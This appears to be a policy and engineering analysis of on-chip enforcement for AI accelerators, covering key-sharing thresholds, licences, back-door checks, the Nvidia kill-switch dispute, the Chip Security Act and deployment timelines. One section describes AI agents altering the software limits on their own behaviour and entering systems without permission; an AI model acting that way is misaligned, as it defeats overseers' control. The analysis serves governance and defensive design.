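None of these enclosures appears to have been publicly tested with working AI accelerators inside. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips. They suggest starting with FPGAs if chip designers won't cooperate. Tests on FPGAs could cover sensors and responses, but a realistic trial of the enclosure would also need as much heat as an accelerator produces, which a simple heater could supply without risking a real chip.

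A designer who wants to stay close to proven technology could enclose only the enforcement module, which produces little heat and rarely needs repair. The module could use much the same mesh and key erasure as today's security cards, and the accelerator could keep its ordinary cooler. The connection between them would be exposed, so this design would also need the pairing scheme's lock on the compute die. An attacker would probably target that lock, which the module's enclosure would not protect. To resist a state attacker, the lock would need further protection, such as many separate gating circuits or a thin barrier over the die.

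## Controlling the keys, the updates and the power to stop chips

A physical barrier doesn't restrain the people who sign the module's licences and updates. If one regulator signs every licence and each lasts a week, that regulator can stop a million accelerators within about a week by not issuing new ones. Someone who steals the licence-signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. The update-signing key is even more dangerous, because its holder can change the rules the module enforces.

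Chip companies already have some power to stop their chips. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could in principle release a version that blocked computation, but customers could keep using the old version. Compulsory updates would remove that choice, and whoever signed them could then shut down the whole fleet.

### Three signatures out of five

To keep any one party from having this power, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the module accept an update only when *k* of *n* listed parties have signed it. In their pseudocode, the module hashes the new firmware, then checks the signatures one at a time against the listed public keys. It skips signatures from unlisted parties and repeat signatures from the same party, and accepts the update after counting *k* valid ones.

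If five governments hold one key each and an update needs three signatures, a thief who copies one key still needs two more. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of signers, so any three of the governments could approve an update that replaces the stolen key. Until a chip installs that update, it will still count the thief's signature toward the three.

If B loses its key, any three of the other four governments can replace it in the same way. After a second loss, the three governments that still had keys would all have to agree to replace the missing ones. A third loss would be permanent, since two governments can't approve anything, including new keys.

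If C refuses to sign, the others can go ahead without it, because blocking an update takes three refusals. Even if all three problems occurred at once, A, D and E could still approve new keys for A and B, because A has its own copy of the stolen key. The arrangement fails badly only if a thief gets three keys, because the thief could then approve an update that removed the honest governments from the list. Those governments might have to replace the modules to regain control.

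The table compares possible thresholds, assuming for illustration that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost over the life of the system, independently of the other keys.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block approval | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that losses leave too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
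| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five keys balances the two risks, but the low figures hold only if the keys are independent. If all five governments kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in it could expose every key, whatever the threshold.

The pseudocode leaves some checks to the rest of the system. It doesn't check the version number, so on its own it would accept an old release that the signers had once approved. It also identifies duplicates by the signer's name rather than the key, so if someone registered the same key under two names, its holder would get two votes.

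### Different thresholds for different decisions

Petrie and Aarne would require a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting, such as a limit on FLOP, within a fixed range. This is safe only if the module enforces the range with code that a settings file can't alter. Otherwise, the smaller majority could use a settings change to take over the module.

Licences need a separate threshold from updates because the chips stop if governments can't agree on a licence, whereas they keep running under the existing rules if governments can't agree on an update. With a threshold of four out of five, any two governments could stop every chip by refusing to sign. With a threshold of two out of five, four governments would have to refuse, but a government that broke the treaty could keep its own chips running with the help of one ally.

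No threshold avoids both problems. A treaty should require few signatures for a licence if its members mainly fear a shutdown, and more if they mainly fear a violator with allies. The threshold for updates can stay high in both cases, since delaying an update usually does less immediate harm than stopping a data centre.

Another concern is that a government could secretly approve an update. A signature proves that a government approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. A government accused of approving a back door for an ally could therefore have trouble clearing itself. Modules could accept only updates that appear in a public log, like the logs of website certificates, which would make secret updates much harder to install.

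### Making owners install an update

Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an old version, but it doesn't make them install a new one. For a module that only attests to past work, Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient, because the attestation shows which version of the rules the chip was following. A regulator can reject a report from an outdated version. Voluntary updates aren't enough for a module that has to enforce new rules.

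Their solution is to put a minimum version number in each licence. Suppose a chip is running version 7 when the signers approve version 8. The next licence gives 8 as the minimum, so the chip stops when its current licence runs out and restarts only after the owner installs version 8.

With three-month licences, an owner could put off the new rules for up to three months. If the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker could compare the two versions to find the flaw, then exploit it during the delay. Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more work for the owner. For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Licences could arrive through it frequently with no risk of secrets leaving through it. This wouldn't work for licences that depend on random nonces.

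### A baseline that nobody can revoke

Signers could also use a compulsory update to impose rules that an owner never agreed to. As a safeguard, Petrie and Aarne propose a minimal version of the rules that every chip could always fall back on. This baseline, which they liken to a bill of rights, would reduce the accelerator's performance, but no later update could remove it.

The right performance level is hard to choose because an owner could ignore the signers and still do dangerous work if it is too high, but the baseline offers almost no protection if it is too low. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 100,000 chips running at 10 per cent speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and at 1 per cent in more than nine months. A percentage that suits small owners may therefore not suit very large ones.

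According to Petrie and Aarne, a more serious drawback is that nobody can patch the baseline without the owner's cooperation. A module can't reliably distinguish a security fix from a new restriction that the signers call a security fix. If the signers could replace the baseline to fix a flaw, they could also replace it with something stricter, and the owner would lose the guarantee. The module therefore has to keep accepting the original version, even if it has flaws.

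This makes the baseline a permanent exception to rollback protection. An attacker who found a flaw in it could switch a fully updated chip to the baseline and exploit the flaw there. Honest owners might install a fix voluntarily, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would refuse.

The designer can reduce this risk by making the baseline very simple. For example, a fixed circuit could cap the chip's clock speed whenever the chip lacked a valid licence. The circuit would have no software to attack and would be easier to prove correct than a program that counts FLOP across a cluster, but any error in it would last for the life of the chip.

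### Checking the module for back doors

Sharing the keys doesn't help if the module contains a secret way around them. Each government that relies on the module needs evidence that nobody added one during design or manufacture. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip companies rush to release products and their customers can rarely judge a chip's security. The alternatives are an open design that all parties review, a new one that they develop together from scratch, or overlapping parts from rival blocs.

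An open design lets anyone look for mistakes, but a deliberate weakness can be subtle enough to survive public review. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, so it is especially relevant to a module that depends on unpredictable nonces. Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers explain every choice to their rivals in detail, so that any choice without a good justification stands out. This would make sabotage harder, but it wouldn't show that the factory had built the approved design.

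Petrie and Aarne propose checking for altered chips by scanning a random sample of finished ones and comparing the images with the published design. The result applies only to the sample, and an attacker may not need to alter many chips. If a factory put a back door into 100 chips out of a million, with those 100 all meant for one rival, inspectors who scanned one chip in 1,000 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of picking any of them. Some changes to a transistor's electrical behaviour might also be hard to see in an image.

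Some or all of the module's logic could also run on an FPGA. Auditors can inspect its configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical alterations easier to spot. Designers can also load different configurations that do the same job, so a factory wouldn't know in advance which part of the chip would handle a key or a licence. But the factory that makes the blank FPGA could still tamper with it. The circuit that loads the configuration is particularly sensitive, because an owner who controlled it could replace the module's logic.

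#### Processors from rival makers

Several processors from different makers could run the same instructions and compare their answers. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each bloc makes one processor and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can then secretly permit forbidden work on its own. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that either bloc can sabotage the chip by making its processor give a wrong answer, which locks the device.

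With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty or compromised processor can neither permit forbidden work nor stop the chip. This requires a third maker independent of the other two, which could be hard to find if most countries belong to one bloc or the other. All three could also be wrong if the rules they implement contain a mistake.

A circuit still has to compare the answers and act on the result. An attacker who controlled it could ignore the vote, so Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. They also suggest that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. They reject this exchange for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that made its rival's processors could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to stop the rival's chips.

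These methods work best together. An open design with sampled imaging seems the most practical starting point, and voting is worth the extra cost when rival governments have to share control. Physical protections will be harder to agree on than logic, because engineers can often formally verify a circuit but not an enclosure.

### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report in which the regulator raised "serious security issues". The regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted passage names no expert and gives no technical evidence.

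Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia published its denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the following week in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes it as an effort to reassure regulators and the public. The denial was also aimed at American policymakers who wanted the company to add such controls.

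Three of Nvidia's arguments are relevant to enforcement modules: that no secret back door can be good, that a single control point violates the principle of layered defence, and that users should control any feature that can disable their hardware. Nvidia accepts optional software such as a phone's remote-wipe function, but compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

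The argument about secrecy doesn't apply to flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne had published their design four months earlier, and its goals already ruled out back doors, which Nvidia also opposes.

The argument about single points of failure applies to some designs more than others. Petrie's thousands of gating circuits would remove the single point of failure from the chip, but if they all accepted licences signed with one key, that key would become one. Requiring signatures from several parties largely solves this, though a logical flaw shared by all the circuits would still be a danger.

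Nvidia's argument about user control is the hardest to answer because an enforcement module has to work against its owner's wishes, even if its design is open and its keys are shared. Supporters have to argue that the benefit justifies giving an outside authority this power, as people accept with some other dangerous equipment. For a treaty, they can also argue that a government would agree to the module in advance and might hold one of the keys, but a company that bought a chip under an export rule would have no such say.

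### Tracking without a switch

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed since then. Its 2025 statement supported software that runs with the user's "knowledge and consent", and Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it that December. A year later, the company decided to require some overseas customers to use it, which is in tension with that principle, although the software still can't disable a GPU.

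The requirement covers non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software's open-source agent can read server data but can't change anything. The software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two have cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

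#### How a ping shows location

The technique that lawmakers have discussed most is a ping. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within *t* seconds is at most

*d* = *ct*/2

away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, and the chip needs some time to sign, so the true distance would be smaller.

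An owner can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so they can make the chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area where the chip could be. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key, because an ordinary computer near the landmark could then answer while the chip was in another country. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse or the network may be down.

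A correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The US Commerce Department therefore introduced separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid.

#### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, later disclosed that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster had nothing in writing from Nvidia, which didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own use of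 location software is stronger evidence that basic tracking is possible, but it doesn't show that tracking would work against a smuggler prepared to attack the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle AI chips to countries such as China. *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could also benefit chip companies by allowing more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

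The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported the next day, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that negotiators had made only minimal changes to it and to two related bills. Negotiators had not yet released the defence bill and Congress had not yet passed it, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

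The version that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June is therefore probably a good guide to the final text. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets this timetable for the Commerce Department:

| Time after the Act becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms, their costs and the department's plans |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
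| One year | Issue the final rule and require a security mechanism for AI chips sent abroad |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Study possible improvements and report to Congress |
| Up to two years after a study | Decide whether to require the improvements |

#### Location verification

The required mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters in Congress presented this as a duty to verify location. The bill's text gives the Commerce Department more choice. The department can accept pings, regular on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or another method that gives significant confidence. It can also set different requirements for different regions.

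The Act would not direct the department to require location mechanisms that need physical hardware changes. A firmware update could be enough, so the Act gives chip companies little reason to build an enforcement module. It also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, and the department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

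*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill as too weak and too slow. Rehman has no legal training but makes a sound point that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman also notes that the department now has a year to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027, and improved mechanisms might not follow until late 2030.

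Rehman also criticizes the Act for allowing, but not requiring, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Such a record could become part of the registry that treaty inspectors would need in order to notice missing chips, though it would leave out the many chips in the United States.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, enough for ten employees. Their listed tasks are writing rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and do not include inspecting data centres around the world.

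#### The required studies

The later studies could be more useful to a module's designer than the tracking requirement. They must cover ways to prevent tampering, including the effect on a chip's performance and the risk of introducing new vulnerabilities. They must also estimate the cost of tampering with chips or getting around the mechanisms on a large scale, which is missing from the break-even calculation. Part of each report may be classified, so designers outside government might not see that estimate.

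The purpose of these studies has narrowed. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changed one of their aims from dealing with unauthorised use of chips to dealing with diversion. The June 2026 text still allows, but does not require, the department to examine other methods of preventing unauthorised use, which could include a gate.

#### No duty to build a gate

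The Act states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Act therefore imposes no duty to build such a mechanism, but it doesn't plainly forbid the department from trying to require one under its power to order improvements. Any such attempt would probably be challenged in court.

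The other measures in progress don't appear to require a gate either. Eastland describes the AI Overwatch Act as blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricting remote access, while the Match Act restricts chipmaking equipment. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a House bill that would require licences for chip exports. "Licence" here means government permission to ship a product, which the chip itself never checks.

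The closest thing to a mandatory gate was a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal for on-chip location checks and "boot restrictions", mentioned in TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. A boot restriction would be a simple gate that stops a chip from starting unless it meets some condition. No bill or rule with such a requirement appears to have been close to taking effect by December 2026.

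## What silicon gating can and cannot do better than software

Supporters of a silicon gate have to show that it can do something cheaper software can't, because no law requires one. The gate's main advantage is that whoever controls the host computer can't simply switch it off. But it takes years to deploy, is hard to repair, and gives less information about a job's purpose than software on the host can.

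### Five approaches compared

The table compares five ways to control an accelerator. The entries for a separate module and for logic spread through the die are judgements based on published designs, because nobody appears to have attacked a finished version of either.

| Approach | Cost of a bypass | Does the bypass scale? | View of the workload | Repairing a flaw | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
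| Host software | Very low for an administrator | Yes, by copying a program or setting | Code, data and users' questions | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| TEE-backed software | Low: run the work outside the TEE. Forging a record costs more | Yes | Everything that runs inside the TEE | Usually a patch; sometimes a new chip | Months, on recent chips |
| Signed firmware | Moderate: find a flaw, steal the signing key or disturb the signature check | Yes for a flaw or key; less for physical attacks | Commands and counters | An update, if the owner installs it | About a year, by Petrie's estimate |
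| Separate module | High if an enclosure protects the module and its link | Yes for a logical flaw; less for physical attacks | Whatever passes through it or the die reports | An update for programmable parts | Sooner as a plug-in card; years as a chiplet |
| Logic spread through the die | Probably very high, but nobody has measured it | Yes for a flaw shared by all blocks; otherwise chip by chip | Very little | New chips | Roughly four to eight years |

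TEE-backed software is good at producing records. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing ways to show how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's method, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, security keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loads. A session key then signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check what ran inside the TEE.

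A logical flaw can spread quickly under all five approaches. Silicon is clearly better when an attacker has to physically work on each chip or when the attacker is software running on the host.

### An untrusted operator or AI agent

An operator with administrator rights can delete a monitoring program, change its settings or send it false readings. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent creates much the same problem even when the operator is honest. An agent is most useful when it can run commands, start programs and change files, but those permissions may also let it change the limits on its own behaviour if the software enforcing them runs on the same machine.

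In 2026 AI agents got into systems they had no permission to use, including production machine-learning infrastructure in an incident El-Hadedy cites. A gate in silicon could still limit what such an agent did with the accelerators, but only if software on the host could not reset the gate, load a new key or change its rules.

An agent with only software access can't cut a wire or open a chip package, and the owner presumably wants the gate to work. Gating such an agent therefore needs much less physical protection than enforcing a treaty does. A small, formally verified circuit might be enough, and a cloud company could want one for its own safety. Signed firmware might also work, though an agent good at finding software flaws could seriously threaten it.

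The weak point would then be whoever issues the licences. An agent in control of the host can't forge a licence, but it can request one just as the operator would. If the licensing service renews every licence automatically, the agent will keep getting them. Renewal must therefore depend on something outside the agent's control, such as a person's approval or a separate monitoring system.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

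A complete shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip, so people may hesitate to order one on weak evidence. Ma and colleagues propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its memory system. Their circuits would reduce the size or bandwidth of the L2 cache (fast memory shared by the whole chip), increase its delay, or limit how often each core can access its local memory.

In simulations of an Nvidia A100 running matrix multiplications from language models, cutting the cache to one eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80 per cent during prefill, when a model processes its input, but hardly changed it during decode, when the model generates an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance mainly during decode. All four controls together would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The chip settled at its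 new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

These simulations cover inference, so they don't show how much the controls would slow training. Training also uses large matrix multiplications, and restricting the cache's size would probably slow it more than adding delay would. But even if training slowed by 80 per cent, 100,000 H100s would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks instead of three days, under the earlier assumptions.

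Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip. A signed message from an outside authority can trigger the slowdown, but they acknowledge that an attacker may try to block it. Petrie's deadman's switch avoids this problem, so a better design would have the chip run slowly by default and reach full speed only with a current licence.

### Flaws that need new chips

A company can often patch host software within hours, but a mistake in a fixed circuit lasts for the life of the chip. Ansari notes that fixed cryptographic circuits have the same limitation and must be replaced if researchers break the algorithm.

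Because AI computing power is growing so quickly, a gate flaw that is discovered late could affect most of the world's stock. That stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Suppose that growth continues, every new chip has a gate, and someone finds a flaw two years after the first gated chips ship. If corrected chips take another year to arrive, the stock will have grown 27-fold since the launch, and about 96 per cent of it will have the flawed gate.

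Pairing a simple fixed lock with a programmable module, as suggested earlier, would limit the damage. Putting several independent lock designs on each chip also helps if the flaw lets unauthorised work through, because the other designs still block it. But if the flaw wrongly locks the chip, the other designs can't help, and each one adds another possible cause of failure.

### Timing, checking and speed

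Petrie argues that adding security blocks would be fairly routine, because chip designers already use many circuits from outside suppliers. He concedes, however, that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout. At 1.7 GHz, each step of a calculation has 0.59 nanoseconds to finish. If a block added 0.02 nanoseconds to a path with no time to spare, the clock would have to slow by about 3 per cent. The designer therefore has to find thousands of paths that are essential to the chip but have time to spare. A proof that one block is correct covers every copy, but someone still has to check how each copy connects to the chip.

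The blocks may also be larger than Petrie hopes. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against side channels and induced faults. If protection tripled the size of a complete 63,000-transistor signature checker, 10,000 protected checkers would take up about 2.4 per cent of an H100's transistors. This estimate is probably too high for Petrie's main design because its blocks contain no secret that could leak, though they would still need protection against faults.

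Checking a licence once a day barely slows a chip, but the overhead rises when the hardware has to check every job or all the data. WADJET's ten-microsecond delay would slow very short kernels considerably, and encrypting a chip's external links could take about 4 per cent of its capacity. Petrie and Aarne point out that an interlock may need upgrading as accelerators get faster, whereas a passive meter can stay the same for longer.

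### False stops

Even very reliable blocks could stop many chips by mistake if each chip has thousands of them. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, all of which must work, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one locks is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, about 1,000 would stop.

How serious this is depends on whether the one-in-a-million chance applies to a block's whole life or to each daily licence. If it applies to the whole life, 1,000 stops over several years would add little to the 13,800 hardware interruptions a year that the cluster would have at the Llama 3 rate, and factory tests could catch blocks that never worked. If it applies to each daily licence, about 1,000 chips would stop each day, which is 26 times the ordinary rate of interruptions. To keep false stops to one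 a day across the cluster, each block could wrongly lock only once in a billion licences.

Redundancy can make false stops extremely rare. The designer could let the chip work around any two locked blocks, pair the blocks so that either one can keep a path open, or group them in threes so that any two determine whether the path stays open. The table compares these arrangements, using the one-in-a-million chance of a false lock. The last column uses the earlier example of an attack that works on 99.9 per cent of blocks at the first attempt.

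| Arrangement | Chips wrongly stopped out of 100,000 | Chance that the attack unlocks a chip |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 blocks must work | About 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Any two blocks may be locked | About 0.02 | 0.28% |
| 5,000 pairs, with either block enough | About 0.0005 | 99.5% |
| 3,333 groups of three, with two needed | About 0.001 | 99% |

Pairing blocks almost eliminates false stops, but it also removes most of the protection against a reliable attack. The attacker fails only if both blocks in some pair resist, and the chance of that is one in a million for each pair. Letting the chip work around two blocks weakens security much less, but it requires spare routes, and auditors would have to make sure that an attacker couldn't use them to avoid the other blocks.

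Pairs also undermine the benefit of using different designs. If each pair contains one block of design A and one of design B, a logical flaw in either can unlock the whole chip. A two-out-of-three vote among three designs avoids this, just as it does with processors from rival makers. The vote is better against design mistakes, while working around two blocks is better against an attack that occasionally fails.

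None of these arrangements helps if the failures have a common cause, such as an outage at the licensing service or a counting error in every design. Slowing a wrongly locked chip instead of stopping it might not help either. In ordinary synchronous training, the other chips wait for the slowest one, so a single chip running at a fifth of its normal speed could slow the whole cluster until someone removed that chip.

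### Work whose purpose is unclear

Software on the host can examine the model, the data and the users' questions, while a circuit that only counts operations has access to none of these. A stricter limit on operations is a poor substitute for that information. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original model, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about three days. A gate that blocked every job of that size would also block much ordinary business and academic work.

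Limits on training also leave inference unrestricted, and developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Ansari found almost no published work on hardware controls for inference.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, deals with this by having the chip meter a budget while people outside the hardware decide whether an agent has caused harm and whether to renew its licence. This division is realistic, but the gate can be only as good as those people's information, much of which would have to come from software.

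### Work on ungated chips

An owner who wants to avoid a gate can use chips that don't have one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s at around the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of that capacity, or 150,000 H100s, worked together as efficiently as it would in a single data centre, it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would need 19 days.

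Old chips may not have to be in one place to train a model. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers combined their results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training, but they make old chips in scattered locations more useful.

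A developer could also split a job between cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting threshold. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Shared licensing records could expose such splitting on gated chips, but on ungated chips regulators would need the cloud companies to compare their customers' use.

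### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. This includes 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, a range they call rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years are for the new chips to displace the old ones, based on Epoch AI's data.

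The displacement figure comes from a period when Nvidia's installed computing power multiplied by about 2.3 each year, according to Epoch AI. If every new chip has a gate and nobody retires old ones, the ungated share after *t* years is 1/2.3ᵗ, or about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. The formula fits the past fairly well. It predicts that older chips make up 19 per cent of installed computing power two years after a new generation appears, and the actual figures were 21 per cent for the A100's generation and 23 per cent for the H100's.

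Growth was faster in 2025. If the stock triples every year, it takes only 2.0 to 3.0 years to reach the same ungated shares.

| | Growth of 2.3 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 to 4 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Displacement | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 2.0 to 3.0 years |
| Total | 3.7 to 7.9 years | 3.0 to 7.0 years |
| If work began in December 2026 | Late 2030 to late 2034 | Late 2029 to late 2033 |

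The newer data therefore shorten the estimate somewhat, but design time is now the larger uncertainty. Nvidia's recent releases suggest that some of that time could be saved. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of the A100 to June 2020, the H100 to late 2022 and the B200 to late 2024, so new generations arrive about two years apart. But the B300, an update within a generation, followed the B200 in mid-2025. If Nvidia could add a module in such an update, it might not have to wait for the next generation, though the compute die would still need a lock.

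A new generation can take over sales much faster than it displaces the chips already in use. Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, and nearly 70 per cent of its revenue from computing hardware in the next quarter. Yet by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and only 3 million Blackwell GPUs, not counting China. Epoch AI thinks such chips typically last 3 to 6 years. If designing the gating took 1 to 4 years, the last ungated chips might go out of use 4 to 10 years after work began.

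The formula also assumes that all chip companies take part. If companies making a fifth of new computing power left out the gate, the ungated share would never fall below a fifth. Even if the ungated share falls, the number of ungated chips may not. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which recommends hardware governance as an alternative to restricting access to AI models, acknowledges that older chips will keep working through a long transition. On this schedule, gated chips could ship no earlier than the end of 2027. If the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2026 and again in 2027, it would by then equal 135 million H100s, nearly all of it ungated.

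### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari rated hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step engineering scale. "Currently deployable" corresponds to levels 7 to 9, "near-term" to levels 4 to 6, "requires R&D" to levels 2 and 3, and "speculative" to level 1. These were the ratings in April 2026 for the mechanisms closest to an enforcement module:

| Mechanism | Rating |
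|---|---|
| On-chip FLOP metering | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Compute licensing | Deployable as a reporting rule; requires R&D if the chip enforces it |
| On-chip limits on links between chips | Speculative |

Remote disabling gets a lower political rating because many countries would refuse to give a foreign government that power over their infrastructure.

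Ansari reviewed policy and engineering literature published between 2022 and 2026, and used the more cautious assessment when sources disagreed. The ratings are Ansari's judgement alone, made without an expert panel or an independent check of the sources' transistor counts and timelines. Ansari also didn't assess how much the extra chip area, power and manufacturing work would cost, and that cost could determine whether a company agrees to build a gate.

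WADJET appeared seven months later and would probably justify a higher rating for job gates on small accelerators, which Ansari didn't rate separately. It doesn't change the ratings for metering or off-switches, because nobody has publicly demonstrated either on a data-centre chip against an attacker who owns the chip.

### Firmware now and silicon later

A regulator that relied only on firmware would remain exposed to sophisticated attacks, but waiting for a complete silicon design would leave it with little control over chips for years. Ansari therefore suggests using existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and developing an enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements.

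Firmware and software updates could reach much of the existing stock of AI chips through a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Updating only their chips would leave out the other 29 per cent, which is equivalent to more than 4 million H100s. The five companies also use several kinds of chip, so an update for Nvidia GPUs alone would not cover everything they own.

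Starting with firmware would also let the operators of a licensing service learn how often connections fail, how many chips stop by mistake and how quickly staff can restore them, while engineers could still correct the rules with an update. Petrie and Aarne expect that automated checks developed in TEE-backed software could later run on dedicated hardware, if that hardware had access to the same information about the workload.

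Gated chips could use the same licensing service once they become available. *Resourced Authority* combines a renewable licence, which sets a budget, with a fixed maximum in silicon that no licence can exceed. The chip counts usage locally, so it never has to contact the authority while answering a user's question. A stolen licensing key could unlock the chip only up to the fixed maximum. But that maximum would be hard to choose years in advance and impossible to raise if it were too low.

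The best argument against this plan is that it would restrict only the owners who cooperate. A large cloud company would install the firmware, while a smuggler would keep an older version. Later, a government that objected to gates could keep its old chips or buy from a company that made chips without gates. A strict mandate might even help such companies grow. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study that found that overly strict export controls can speed up chip development in the rival country.

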